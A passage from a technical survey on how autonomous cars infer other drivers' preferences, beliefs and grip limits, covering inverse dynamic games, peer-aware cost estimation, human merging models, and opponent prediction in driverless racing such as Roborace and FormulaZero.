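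In the earlier example, the two converging cars need 4 m more space, and each driver provides γ times the shortfall they expect to remain. Suppose both drivers have a γ of 1, but each believes the other is very accommodating, with a γ of 3. Driver 1 expects driver 2 to provide 2.4 m, leaving a shortfall of 0.8 m, and so provides only 0.8 m. Driver 2 does the same, and the gap ends up 2.4 m short instead of the 0.8 m both expected. A level-1 observer divides the 0.8 m each driver provided by the actual shortfall of 2.4 m and infers a γ of 0.33 for each. This estimate reproduces the motion exactly, but it is a third of the true value and makes two moderate drivers look aggressive.

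The opposite mistake makes the drivers look generous. If each believes the other has a γ of 0.5, both provide 1.6 m and the level-1 estimate is 2. When both true values are 1, the estimate equals 1 divided by the γ that each driver believes the other has, so it reflects their beliefs more than their preferences.

The observer's error leads to wrong predictions when the situation changes. If the two drivers with an estimated γ of 0.33 meet again after learning each other's true preferences, each will provide 1.33 m, while the observer still expects 0.8 m. If driver 1 next has to leave room for a parked car, with nobody to share the effort, driver 1 will provide 2 m, while the observer expects 1 m.

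Khan and colleagues use a deadlock to illustrate the problem. One driver wants to move into the lane another driver occupies, but each is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for, and both drive so cautiously that neither makes progress. A level-1 observer sees two cars staying in their lanes and may conclude that both drivers want to stay there.

### A separate imagined game for each driver

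In the notation of Khan and colleagues, θ^{i,j} is what driver i thinks driver j prefers, and θ^{i,i} is driver i's own preference. Each driver solves the game as if their estimates were right and then carries out their own part of the solution. The recorded motion therefore combines pieces of different games and need not be an equilibrium of any of them. To recover the estimates, the observer repeats four steps:

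1. Guess every driver's preferences and every driver's beliefs about the others.
2. For each driver, solve the game which that driver imagines, and keep only that driver's own trajectory.
3. Put these trajectories together and measure the mismatch with the recording.
4. Calculate how the mismatch would change if each guess changed slightly, and adjust the guesses to reduce it.

The fourth step differentiates the game's solution in the same way as Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora's solver. The imagined games are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

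Preferences have two indices in this method, but the dynamics f^j have only one. Every imagined game uses the same equations of motion for car j, so the method can represent a driver who is wrong about what another driver wants, but not one who is wrong about what the other car can do. Suppose driver 1 is in the loaded truck, which can provide no more than 0.8 m. Both drivers have a γ of 1 and both know this, but driver 2 hasn't realised how slow the truck is. Driver 2 expects the truck to provide 1.33 m and provides the same. An observer whose equations lack the truck's limit can explain the motion by giving driver 1 a γ of 0.5 and driver 2 the mistaken belief that it is 1. The observer correctly detects that driver 2 is mistaken, but concludes that the mistake is about driver 1's preferences when it is about the truck.

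Level-1 inference is the special case in which all the drivers' beliefs agree, so the best level-2 explanation always fits at least as well as the best level-1 explanation. A closer fit alone is therefore not evidence that drivers misunderstand each other. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the level-1 error that depends on how much the drivers' imagined games differ. In small two-player games of three time steps, level-2 inference fitted clearly better when the players' beliefs were far apart.

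The extra freedom makes the answer harder to determine. In the example, driver 1 will provide 0.8 m whenever the γ they expect of driver 2 equals four times their own γ, minus 1. A γ of 0.5 with a belief of 1 therefore fits as well as a γ of 1 with a belief of 3. Khan and colleagues also prove that the level-2 problem is non-convex even for the simple linear games, so the search can stop at an explanation that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists.

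### The lane-change experiment

The main experiment simulates two cars on a two-lane road. Their dynamics are a double integrator, in which the controls are accelerations and integrating them twice gives the positions. This is even simpler than the unicycle model because it has no heading. Each driver's hidden preference is their desired sideways position, which for both is 1 m, the centre of the top lane.

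Khan and colleagues first ran 64 simulations to find out how mistaken beliefs affect traffic. In each one, they set each driver's belief about the other's target to a value between 0.5 and 4 m. No observer inferred anything in these runs. In many of them, the second car changed lanes early, sometimes with an abrupt swerve. In others, it changed lanes only after a deadlock, or never. Some pairs with mistaken beliefs still merged without difficulty.

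They then applied both kinds of inference to one run, which began in deadlock and ended in a successful lane change. Early on, both methods estimated the drivers' targets at about 2 m, the middle of the road, when the true value was 1 m. By the end, both estimates were correct. Level-2 inference was therefore no better at inferring the drivers' targets, and it did not avoid the initial misreading that motivated the method.

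The method added estimates of the drivers' beliefs. During the deadlock these were wrong too, because the method inferred that each driver expected the other to head for the middle of the road. Once the second car began to move across, the method recovered the second driver's mistaken belief. It recovered the first driver's only in part, finding that this driver expected the other car to stay towards the bottom of the road. By then the cars had moved apart, so the first driver's belief no longer affected the motion and the recording held no further evidence of it. For the same reason, LUCIDGames cannot infer drivers' aggressiveness when their cars are far apart.

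One run is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be in general. It suggests that a level-1 observer who keeps watching can recover from a misunderstanding between drivers, because the drivers eventually do what they want. An observing car that has to act during the deadlock cannot wait for that to happen.

### Cars that learn about each other at the same time

To interpret the other car's motion, a car taking part in the interaction needs to know what the other driver expects it to do. Soltanian and Zhang (2026) point out in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* that existing methods often assume the other agent is an expert who already knows the first agent's preferences. If both cars are still learning each other's preferences, this assumption biases what each infers.

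In the earlier example of the converging cars, suppose both true values of γ are 1, but each driver initially believes the other's is 3. Each provides 0.8 m. If driver 1 assumes that driver 2 knows driver 1's γ is 1, driver 1 infers from driver 2's 0.8 m that driver 2's γ is 0.5, half the true value. If driver 1 instead accounts for driver 2 expecting a γ of 3, driver 1 infers the correct value of 1. If the encounter repeated, the biased estimate would go from 0.5 to 1.33 to 0.86 before settling near 1. These early errors may not matter over a long drive, but cars cross an intersection only once, so the estimate has no time to settle.

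Soltanian and Zhang's algorithm, N-PACE, corrects the bias by having each car keep a running copy of what the other has learned about it. At each time step the car does the following:

1. It solves the game using its own true preferences and its current estimate of the other car's, and applies the resulting control.
2. It solves a second game using estimates for both cars, including the other car's presumed estimate of it. The solution predicts what the other car will do and what the other car expects it to do.
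3. It compares both predictions with what the two cars did, and updates both estimates.

The basic update is

new estimate = old estimate − α × (predicted action − observed action) × slope

where α is the learning rate and the slope is how much the predicted action changes when the estimate changes. If the other car brakes harder than predicted, the estimate shifts towards values that would have predicted harder braking. For games in which each car's action depends linearly on its own hidden parameter, Soltanian and Zhang prove that the estimates converge if α is small enough and the motion stays informative. With the expert assumption, the estimates may fail to converge however small α is.

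The experiment tested the algorithm on two simulated cars approaching an intersection at right angles. Each car could only accelerate or brake along a straight line, and each had a hidden weight between 20 and 50 on keeping its distance, with lower weights meaning more aggressive driving. The experiment used the same 300 random pairs of weights for each method.

| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average crossing time (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
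|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars know each other's weights | 0 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Each assumes the other knows its weight | 13 | 1.59 | 4.92 |
| Each plans for the worst weight the other could have | 2 | 1.65 | 6.23 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 0.1 | 1 | 1.52 | 5.42 |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 5.44 |
| N-PACE with signalling, weight 10 | 0 | 1.49 | 5.45 |

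Dropping the expert assumption removed about two thirds of the collisions and hardly changed the crossing time. Planning for the worst case led to two fewer collisions than N-PACE, but that difference is too small to rank them on safety. Worst-case planning was also slower and took more effort.

Signalling removed the remaining collisions. Each car tracks the other's estimate of its preferences, so it can also choose actions that correct that estimate. Soltanian and Zhang add a penalty to the car's cost function, equal to a weight times the squared error in the other car's next estimate. A car that is going to give way might then brake a little earlier than it needs to. With a weight of 1, the cars crossed about as fast as fully informed cars but used roughly 12% more control effort than with N-PACE alone.

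These results depend on each car having an accurate model of how the other learns. Soltanian and Zhang tested N-PACE with inaccurate models in a lane merge. Both cars started with an estimate of 100 for the other's weight, but each assumed that the other had started from a random value between 30 and 170. N-PACE still converged to the true weights in all 50 runs, and began to diverge only with larger errors. It also tolerated errors of up to 55% in the assumed initial variance, which affects how quickly the other car learns. This tolerance is encouraging for automated cars whose makers could agree on a learning rule. A human driver may have no such rule, and Soltanian and Zhang name human interaction as a case where the learning dynamics may be unknown.

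### What human drivers suppose about each other

People may not estimate each other's preferences. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, describe a driver who forecasts where the other car could be without estimating what its driver wants. The forecast starts from the other car's position, speed and average acceleration over the past four seconds. It then allows for comfortable changes in acceleration, up to 1 m/s² either way. For a car travelling steadily at 10 m/s, that covers positions from 18 to 22 m further along after two seconds. The range widens if the car has recently behaved inconsistently. Half of the forecast's probability follows this distribution, and the other half follows a broader one that allows for surprises such as emergency braking.

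The driver in this model plans a constant acceleration that keeps the car near its desired speed, then works out the chance of a collision under this plan, given the forecast. If the chance exceeds a personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If the chance stays below a second, lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver treats the conflict as over and returns to normal driving. The thresholds depend on the cars' relative position and speed, since the driver behind usually has more reason to act.

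Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with 18 people, who drove in nine fixed pairs in a simulator with a view from above. Two roads merged into one, and the cars would collide if both kept their initial speed. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither had right of way. Because of a curtain and headphones, they could communicate only through the motion of their cars. Each pair completed 110 trials, making 990 in total, and the researchers then ran the model for the same number.

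Human drivers collided in 28 trials and the model's simulated drivers in 29. In the other trials, the average gap at the merge point was 4.5 m for people and 4.8 m for the model. The model also reproduced pairs in which one driver did nearly all the collision avoidance, by giving the passive driver a higher risk threshold. The upper thresholds ranged from about 0.49 to 0.74. The model predicted the gap for a particular pair in a particular situation less well, and its simulated drivers occasionally stopped completely, which the human drivers never did.

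The thresholds came from the same 990 trials, so the model was not tested on new drivers. However, the fitting used only how far each person's speed had changed after the first second of control, which makes the agreement on gaps and on who merged first more impressive. Siebinga and colleagues also tuned some of the other parameters by hand to match the data. Each pair met 110 times, often enough to learn each other's habits, yet a model with a four-second memory matched their average behaviour. People can apparently manage a simple merge without beliefs about each other's preferences. The experiment doesn't show that they have no such beliefs, because it did not compare the model with one that included them.

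A driver who forecasts another vehicle's position also doesn't need to separate the vehicle from its driver. They can expect a truck to gain speed slowly without deciding whether the engine or the driver is responsible. If people do think this way, a level-2 observer who fits their motion will attribute to them detailed beliefs about each other's preferences that they never held. Those fitted beliefs might still predict well, but the observer should not treat them as what the drivers were thinking.

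The model is harder to use in reverse, to infer a driver's threshold from motion. When a driver acts, an observer learns only that the perceived risk was above the driver's upper threshold. The strength of the action gives no further information about that threshold, so the observer can infer little from a single merge.

### The cost of each further level

Level-1 inference needs one set of preferences per driver. Level-2 inference needs one for every ordered pair of drivers, including each driver paired with themselves, so three drivers require nine sets and five require 25. A third level, covering what each driver thinks the others believe, would require 27 sets for three drivers and 125 for five. Soltanian and Zhang describe their own method as computationally demanding for large numbers of agents, even though it tracks far fewer quantities.

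N-PACE avoids the regress by making the estimates common knowledge, though the preferences themselves stay private. If both cars start from the same estimates, see the same motion and know each other's learning rules, each can calculate the other's current estimates exactly, so a third level would add nothing. Human drivers may not meet these conditions.

The simpler assumption causes little error when the drivers' beliefs are nearly right. In the example with two converging cars, if each driver believes the other's γ is 1.1 when it is 1, the level-1 estimate is 0.91. The assumption is also adequate for predicting cars that are too far apart for their drivers' beliefs to affect their motion, or for analysing a long recording in which drivers have had time to show what they want. It is least reliable in short, close encounters between strangers, where a wrong belief can determine the outcome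 before anyone can correct it.

An observing car may not need the full level-2 calculation even then. The other drivers' beliefs about what it will do matter most to its safety. With two other drivers, the car could estimate four sets of numbers, two for the drivers' preferences and two for what each driver thinks the car prefers. This estimate leaves out what the two drivers think of each other, which the car would need only if a misunderstanding between them could put it in danger.

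## Separating an opponent's grip from its driving style in Roborace

An observing car doesn't need to model what drivers believe about each other if the other cars never react to anyone. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for Trajectory Prediction of Autonomous Race Cars* (Reiter, Messerer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case in Roborace, a competition for driverless electric race cars. A real car drove on a real track against virtual opponents, and a simulator reported the movements of up to six of them to the car's software from about 200 m away. The organisers gave these opponents different racing software, so they differed in performance and driving style, and none blocked or otherwise responded strategically to the real car.

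There was therefore no game to solve, but the other vehicles' physical capabilities were unknown. Reiter and colleagues argue that a predictor cannot start with a fully specified model of an opponent's vehicle in this setting, and cannot observe the opponent for long enough before overtaking to identify one. So they use the same trajectory to estimate both the opponent's physical limits and its driving style.

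### What the cars still share

The method treats very little as common to all the cars. They race on a known track, they all want to go fast, and their motion obeys the definitions that link position s, speed v, acceleration a and jerk j, the rate at which acceleration changes:

ds/dt = v,  dv/dt = a,  da/dt = j

These equations hold for anything that moves, whereas the kinematic bicycle model fails when the tyres slip. They also contain nothing about the car, so everything specific to the vehicle has to be expressed through its limits.

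The equations describe motion along a path, which the method predicts separately. Before the race, the software computes a racing line that keeps the bends as gentle as the track allows. It then assumes that an opponent will move gradually from its present course onto that line over the next 300 m. Only the speed along the path remains to be predicted. For this, the software assumes that the opponent chooses its jerk at each step k to minimise

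J = Σ [ w_acc a(k)² + w_jerk j(k)² ] − s(N)

while staying within its limits. The last term rewards the distance covered by the end of the forecast. The two weights, w_acc and w_jerk, represent style. A driver with high weights speeds up and brakes gently, while a driver with weights near zero is aggressive and holds back only at the limits.

The cost penalises acceleration along the path but not sideways acceleration, so no weight describes a dislike of cornering hard. If a driver takes even the tightest bends gently, this will show up mainly as a low cornering limit for the car.

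### Limits drawn around the observed accelerations

To estimate the limits, the software plots each observed acceleration as a point, with sideways acceleration on one axis and forward or backward acceleration on the other. Racing engineers use the same axes for the g-g diagram, which *A Quasi-Steady-State Black Box Simulation Approach for the Generation of g-g-g-v Diagrams* (2025) defines as the maximum accelerations a vehicle can achieve. An observer sees only the accelerations an opponent has used, so Reiter and colleagues draw up to eight straight lines around those points.

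Four of the lines bound acceleration, braking, and cornering to the left and right. The other four are diagonals that cut off the corners of the resulting box, because tyres share their grip between cornering and braking. Without the diagonals, the limits would allow a car that can corner at 8 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² to do both at once, for a total of 11.3 m/s².

For each line, the software chooses the limit c that minimises

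(1/N) Σ max(0, a_i − c) + ω (c − ĉ)²

Here a_i is one of the latest N = 1,000 accelerations, measured in the direction that the line bounds. ĉ is the previous estimate, and ω sets how strongly the new estimate is held near it. Points inside the line add no penalty, and the penalty for points outside grows only in proportion to their distance from the line, so a few noisy readings hardly move it.

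On its own, this formula could raise a limit but never lower it. Reiter and colleagues therefore multiply the previous estimates for cornering, acceleration and braking by a factor r, less than 1, before each round. If an opponent stops approaching a limit, the estimate gradually falls. With a round every two seconds and an r of 0.999, for example, ten minutes of gentle driving would lower the estimated cornering limit from 8 to 5.9 m/s².

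### Style weights from the optimality conditions

Once it has the limits, the software looks for the two weights that make the opponent's last 25 seconds of driving as close to optimal as possible. It searches for the weights and the trajectory together, instead of testing one guess after another, and requires the trajectory to satisfy the conditions that any optimum must meet. Peters and colleagues used the same approach to impose a Nash equilibrium.

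In simplified form, with h ≥ 0 standing for a limit that the opponent must respect, the conditions are

∇J = μ ∇h,  μ ≥ 0,  μ h = 0

together with the equations of motion. The multiplier μ measures how much the driver would gain if the limit were slightly looser. The last condition requires either μ or h to be zero, so a limit can affect the driver's choice only when the car has reached it.

Either-or conditions like this one are hard for solvers to handle, so Reiter and colleagues start with a looser version, in which μh can be slightly above zero, and penalise the looseness to drive it towards zero. They warn that too much looseness can make the weights wrong. One reason is that a limit could then appear to restrain a driver who had not reached it, and the software would attribute to the car some restraint that came from the driver's style.

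Two further adjustments make the estimate steadier. The software counts the last part of the recording less, because the opponent may already have been slowing for a bend that the recording doesn't reach. It also penalises large changes from the previous weights.

### Prediction results

The software updates the limits and weights every two seconds and makes predictions ten times a second. The weight solver took 0.52 seconds on average and 6.2 seconds at worst, and it failed in 5% of runs. These failures are tolerable because the predictor runs separately and can keep using the old weights. The prediction solver failed in 0.2% of runs and took 0.09 seconds on average, but its slowest run took 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 60 m/s covers about 165 m in that time.

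In a simulation with two opponents, the weights took about 200 seconds to settle. That is long for a method designed for brief encounters. A car closing at 5 m/s on an opponent first seen 200 m ahead will catch up in 40 seconds. Reiter and colleagues note that the settling time depends heavily on the settings, particularly on how strongly the new weights are kept close to the previous ones. A looser setting would probably adapt faster but follow noise more closely.

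They compared their forecasts with ones that kept each opponent at its current speed along the same predicted path. The two were about equally accurate over short horizons, but the full method was much more accurate over longer ones, in tests of up to 10 seconds. On the German highways described earlier, a constant-speed forecast beat a fitted driver model over five seconds. A racetrack is different because a car on a straight will soon have to brake for a bend, and the track layout shows roughly where.

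The team also switched off each estimate in turn and measured the errors at 6 and 8 seconds. Estimating the style weights reduced the errors more than estimating the limits did. Reiter and colleagues attribute this to the rather aggressive opponents and the moderate weights the software started with. The comparison therefore partly reflects how far each starting guess was from the truth. If the opponents' cars had had far more grip than the initial cornering limit of 5 m/s² implied, estimating the limits might have mattered more.

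The simulated opponents' speeds came from a separate formula that computes a speed profile for given acceleration limits, not from minimising J, so no choice of weights could reproduce their motion exactly. This makes the test more demanding than those in which the simulated drivers follow the observer's own model, as in LUCIDGames. It also means the opponents had no true weights to compare the estimates with, so the results support the forecasts but cannot establish that the weights measure style.

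### Used grip and available grip

The fitted limits describe the grip an opponent has used, which may be much less than is available. A simplified example shows how this affects the style weights. Suppose a driver on a straight chooses one acceleration a and holds it for six seconds, in 60 steps of 0.1 seconds. This adds 18a metres to the distance covered and, ignoring jerk, adds a penalty of 60 w_acc a². The best choice is a = 0.15 / w_acc, unless the car cannot reach it.

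| | Cautious driver, good car | Bold driver, poor car |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w_acc | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Acceleration the driver would like (m/s²) | 3 | 15 |
| Acceleration the car can reach (m/s²) | 6 | 3 |
| Acceleration observed (m/s²) | 3 | 3 |

The software will fit a limit of about 3 m/s² to both cars. Any weight from 0 to 0.05 then predicts an acceleration of 3 m/s², so the recording cannot narrow the weight within that range, and the result depends on where the search started. If it started above 0.05, it will stop near 0.05 for both drivers and make the bold one look cautious. If it started below 0.05, it will stay at its starting weight and make the cautious driver look bold.

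Fitting the limits first makes this worse, because the software can mistake a driver's restraint for a lower limit before it considers style. The two cars on the 50 m bend posed the same problem, since they moved identically but used different shares of their available grip.

The mistake does little harm while the opponent keeps driving the same way, but it can matter a great deal when the observing car tries to overtake. Suppose an opponent has always braked at 6 m/s² when slowing from 60 to 30 m/s for a certain bend, which takes 225 m. If its car can brake at 9 m/s², it could slow down in 150 m. An observing car that treats 6 m/s² as the physical limit will expect the opponent to start braking 75 m earlier than it has to, and may move into space that the opponent could still occupy by braking later to defend its position.

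Estimating limits and preferences together would avoid giving the limits priority, but it would not provide the missing evidence. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) studied this joint problem for robots in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, also using optimality conditions. They point out that demonstrations are informative about a constraint only if they interact with it, and that uncertainty about the cost function can only reduce what an observer can learn.

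The size of the reduction depends on what behaviour the possible cost functions allow, rather than on how many unknown parameters they contain. In one example, Chou and colleagues tried to infer a box-shaped obstacle from the path of a point moving around it. They recovered the box exactly with 20 unknown weights that all penalised movement, but learned nothing about it with only two weights that could be negative. With negative weights, the demonstrator might have wanted a long path, which would explain the detour without any obstacle.

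By this standard, the Roborace cost function makes inference relatively easy. It has two weights, neither of them negative, and it assumes that every opponent values distance. But the table shows that even this narrow range of preferences leaves the acceleration limit uncertain. Allowing for drivers who hold back to save their tyres would widen the range.

Chou and colleagues handle the remaining uncertainty by checking whether all the explanations that fit the demonstrations agree, which lets their method classify a state as safe, unsafe or undetermined. A racing predictor could similarly record that an opponent can accelerate at at least 3 m/s², and leave the upper limit open until the driver has clearly tried to exceed it.

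### Evidence that would separate them

Emergency manoeuvres help separate grip from driving style because they give even a cautious driver a reason to use all the available grip. If an opponent that normally brakes at 6 m/s² once brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a spinning car, the observer learns that the earlier braking was a choice. If it still brakes at 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent, that is probably close to the grip limit.

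A close challenge from another car can have the same effect. In the simplified example, if a challenge doubles the value both drivers place on distance, the cautious driver accelerates at 6 m/s² and the bold driver stays at 3 m/s². The virtual Roborace opponents did not respond to challenges, so an observer could not use this test on them.

The Roborace software would make poor use of a single emergency anyway. A few hard-braking readings among 1,000 barely move the fitted line, and r would then gradually reduce their effect. Keeping a separate record of the hardest manoeuvre would solve this, provided the observer could rule out sensor error.

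Data from other laps can also help. If a car takes the same bend faster on lap five than on lap two, it may have had grip to spare on lap two, or its grip may have changed in between. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size driverless competition in Abu Dhabi in which every session began on cold tyres, so the software had to cope with changing grip as they warmed up. A car may therefore speed up over the first few laps because its tyres are warming rather than because its driving style is bolder.

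Comparing different bends on the same lap has a similar problem. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, grip commonly varies by 50% around a racetrack, for example from debris or rubber on the surface. They allow for this by dividing the track into cells and giving each one a multiplier that raises or lowers the car's acceleration limits. The Roborace method fits one set of limits for the whole track, so an opponent that slows down for a dusty bend can seem to be driving more cautiously there.

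Hoffmann and colleagues can refine their multipliers with measurements from their own car, which they would not have for a rival's. A team can also deliberately push its own car until it fails, but an observer cannot make an opponent do this. In *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026), for example, a team working with RoboRacer, a small-scale racing platform, raised the acceleration bounds until the car strayed too far from its planned path or speed, left the track or went out of control.

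Even that test does not separate the car from its driver, because the team used three sets of acceleration limits for the same vehicle, depending on which software was driving. The most cautious set allowed 3 m/s² sideways and 1 m/s² for speeding up or braking, which kept the simplest steering controllers stable. The other two were meant to push more capable versions of the software to their limits.

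To predict an opponent, it may be enough to know the combined effect of its grip and driving style. If its software can never brake harder than 6 m/s², the 9 m/s² that the tyres would allow has no effect on the race. The distinction matters for a human driver, or for software that holds some grip in reserve for emergencies. Grip and style are easier to separate when all the cars are identical, as in the FormulaZero experiments, because the observer can measure the limits on its own car.

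### Planners that give every car the same model

Many planners for multi-car races do not estimate opponents' limits. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives every car the same kinematic bicycle model. The planner generates 128 random variations of each car's controls over the next 1.2 seconds and simulates them with the model. It then picks the best variation for each car while holding the other cars' plans fixed. After two rounds, the observing car chooses once more. The cost function rewards getting ahead and blocking, and the planner rejects any plan that leaves the track or comes too close to another car.

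In 42 simulated races against two opponents, the SGTP car won 40, all without a collision, and planned in an average of 0.095 seconds. These are strong results for planning among interacting cars, which the Roborace method does not attempt. However, the opponents ran the same planner and the simulated cars obeyed the same kinematic model, so the races did not test the planner against a car with different limits.

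The planner limits every car's acceleration and steering angle, but not its sideways acceleration in a bend. In the kinematic model, doubling the speed at a fixed steering angle quadruples the sideways acceleration, and the tyres never slide. Li and colleagues take this model from a 2017 paper by Polack and colleagues, which found that it should be used only when sideways acceleration is below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At its average speed of 5.86 m/s, and with a μ of 0.9, the SGTP car would exceed that limit on any bend with a radius of less than about 7.8 m.

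Li and colleagues set the opponents' reference speeds to 90% of normal to encourage close racing. Sideways acceleration depends on the square of speed, so a car at 90% of its usual cornering speed needs only 81% of the usual grip. An observer watching it corner could not tell whether the driver was holding back or the car had 19% less grip and was already at its limit.

Li and colleagues plan to add recognition of opponents' driving styles. If they keep using the same vehicle model for every car, any difference in grip will look like a difference in style.

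The experiments did test how the planner performs with inaccurate forecasts, by adding random errors to the opponents' predicted trajectories. With the larger errors, the time spent in close racing fell by 64%, but 94% of the SGTP car's wins were still free of collisions. This suggests that the planner drives more cautiously when its forecasts are noisy. Unlike these random errors, a wrong estimate of an opponent's grip shifts the forecast in the same direction at every bend.

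Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024), in *α-RACER*, criticise kinematic models in racing for omitting tyre forces, which do not keep growing in proportion to slip. Their own planner uses a dynamic bicycle model in which the sideways force on a tyre is

F = D sin(C arctan(B α))

where α is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it travels. The force rises almost in proportion to α at first, then levels off near its maximum, D. This gives the car a cornering limit that the kinematic model lacks.

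The Audi tests by Bou Ghosn and colleagues support using a more realistic tyre formula. Beyond 0.5g, a bicycle model with a fuller version of this formula had half the error in sideways speed of the same model with linear tyres. The α-RACER races provide little evidence about the criticism because they compared planning methods, not kinematic and dynamic vehicle models. The α-RACER planner won 73 of 99 simulated three-car races against opponents that, like SGTP, repeatedly computed best responses to each other's plans.

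The criticism also applies less to the Roborace method, which has no tyre model but limits cornering using values fitted to each opponent. The equations in α-RACER allow each car its own mass and dimensions but use the same tyre parameters B, C and D for every car. Kalaria and colleagues also compute speed profiles in advance for a range of friction values. An observer could look for the profile that best matches an opponent's speeds, but a driver who held back would match a profile for a car with less grip.

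## Identifying opponents in identical race cars with FormulaZero

In one-make racing, every team competes in the same model of car, so a team can measure a rival's grip limits on its own car and doesn't need to estimate them from the rival's trajectory, the way the Roborace software does. Any consistent difference in how two cars move should come from their software. One-make racing therefore nearly satisfies the assumption behind LUCIDGames and most other inverse games that all cars share the same dynamics and differ only in preferences.

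Several driverless series race identical cars. Five full-size cars competed at Imola in Italy in September 2026, in a race run by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), which said all five had identical hardware (City AM, 2026). According to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026), the fastest qualifier lapped in 97.3 seconds and the fourth-fastest took 2.9 seconds longer. With identical cars, software is a likelier explanation for this gap than a difference in grip, although the tyres may not have been equally warm.

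Fox News' *Driverless racing goes global. Will fans care?* (2026) explains that university teams in the Indy Autonomous Challenge also write software for identical cars. Two cars take turns attacking and defending. The Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026) had used this format only on ovals before bringing it to the Laguna Seca road course in September 2026. Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca* reports that its team set the fastest lap of the time trial but finished second to Unimore, an Italian team, in the passing competition. The difference between the two results suggests that Unimore's software dealt better with another car, though the result of a single event may also depend on luck.

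Roboracer teams race electric cars a tenth of full size, which they build themselves from a common parts list. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *#README* that the June 2026 competition drew 30 teams and was the largest so far. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) used cars of the same scale to study how to race against an opponent whose software is secret.

### A library of opponents built by self-play

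Sinha and colleagues had no recordings of rival teams, so they generated a library of competitive drivers in simulation. During a race, their car estimates which of these drivers its opponent most resembles. Each driver in the library has explicit cost weights, whereas other racing software learns to summarise an opponent as a few abstract numbers.

All the drivers plan in the same way. A neural network proposes goals a short distance ahead, each with a position, a heading and a speed profile. The software fits a smooth curve to each goal, scores each curve on thirteen weighted costs and follows the one with the lowest overall cost. The costs include penalties for sharp steering, hard acceleration, slow progress and closeness to the other car. They also include a penalty for sideways acceleration, which the Roborace cost function leaves out, so a driver can prefer to take bends gently.

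The thirteen weights are the driver's preferences. To find weights that produce fast driving, the training procedure repeats five steps:

1. It changes a driver's weights at random.
2. It simulates a race between two cars that both use the new weights, and records the time of the car that started behind.
3. It keeps the new weights if the time improves. If the time gets worse, it keeps them with a probability that depends on how much worse.
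4. It retrains the driver's network to propose the kinds of goals that the weights favour.
5. It swaps drivers between groups that differ in how strictly they reject slower weights, and gradually makes the groups stricter.

The probability in step 3 is exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the time lost in seconds and β is the group's strictness. Weights that lose half a second are kept 37% of the time when β is 2 and less than 1% of the time when β is 10. Lenient groups explore unusual weights, and the swaps pass the promising ones to stricter groups. Sinha and colleagues ran five groups of 160 drivers for 100 rounds, which took 20 hours on a large server. Drivers in the strictest group averaged 22.95 seconds for two laps.

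Many of these 160 drivers are probably near-duplicates, so the team drew ten of them with a determinantal point process, a random selection rule that favours dissimilar items. It scores the similarity of drivers a and b as

K = exp(−H² / 0.25)

where H is the distance between their weights. The chance of drawing a particular pair is proportional to 1 − K². That is 0.08 for two drivers 0.1 apart and 0.86 for two drivers 0.5 apart, so the second pair is about 11 times as likely.

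Drivers with different weights can still drive identically. For example, doubling all thirteen weights moves a driver a long way by this measure of distance but changes none of the driver's decisions. Still, five drivers sampled by this rule took clearly different lines through the corners. The planned trajectories of all 160 drivers spread out more near bends than on straights, so an observer should learn more about an opponent's identity in the bends.

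### Updating the belief from the opponent's motion

The observing car starts by giving each of the ten drivers a probability of 10%. For each driver it also has a network that calculates how likely that driver would be to make a given move in a given situation. The car applies this network to the opponent's recent moves and converts the result into a loss L, which is low if the driver would probably have moved that way. It then updates the probability w of each driver i:

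new w_i = w_i exp(−ηL_i) / Σ w_j exp(−ηL_j)

The step size η controls how fast the belief changes. Suppose two candidate drivers each have a probability of 50%, their losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1. The first driver's probability rises to 60% after one update and 88% after five identical updates. Since the loss is a rescaled log-likelihood, the update is Bayes' rule with every likelihood raised to a power that depends on η. A small η prevents one odd manoeuvre from eliminating the right driver.

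The car has about 0.1 seconds for each planning step, which is too little to calculate all ten losses. It therefore makes eight random draws from its current belief, with repeats allowed, and calculates losses only for the drivers it has drawn. Statisticians call this kind of task a bandit problem, after a gambler who discovers what a slot machine pays only by playing it. The solution here is a version of an algorithm called EXP3, which replaces L_i in the update with

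(share of draws that were driver i) × L_i / w_i

Dividing by w_i compensates for uneven sampling. If a driver with a probability of 5% comes up once in eight draws, the formula multiplies its loss by 2.5, which makes up for the many steps when that driver does not come up.

Sinha and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected regret, which is the extra loss compared with choosing the best-matching library driver from the start. The limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the limit on average regret per step shrinks over a longer race. This holds even if the opponent behaves inconsistently. However, regret is measured only against drivers in the library, and the proof doesn't show that any of them drives much like the opponent.

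### Planning against the worst nearby belief

A car that trusted its belief completely could attempt a dangerous pass on the strength of a few seconds' evidence. FormulaZero guards against this by scoring each plan under the most unfavourable belief that is still close to the current one:

robust cost = the largest value of Σ q_i c_i

subject to Σ (q_i − w_i)² / w_i ≤ ρ

Here c_i is the cost of the plan if the opponent is driver i, q is any alternative set of probabilities for the drivers, and ρ sets how far q can differ from w. When ρ is zero, the robust cost equals the ordinary expected cost.

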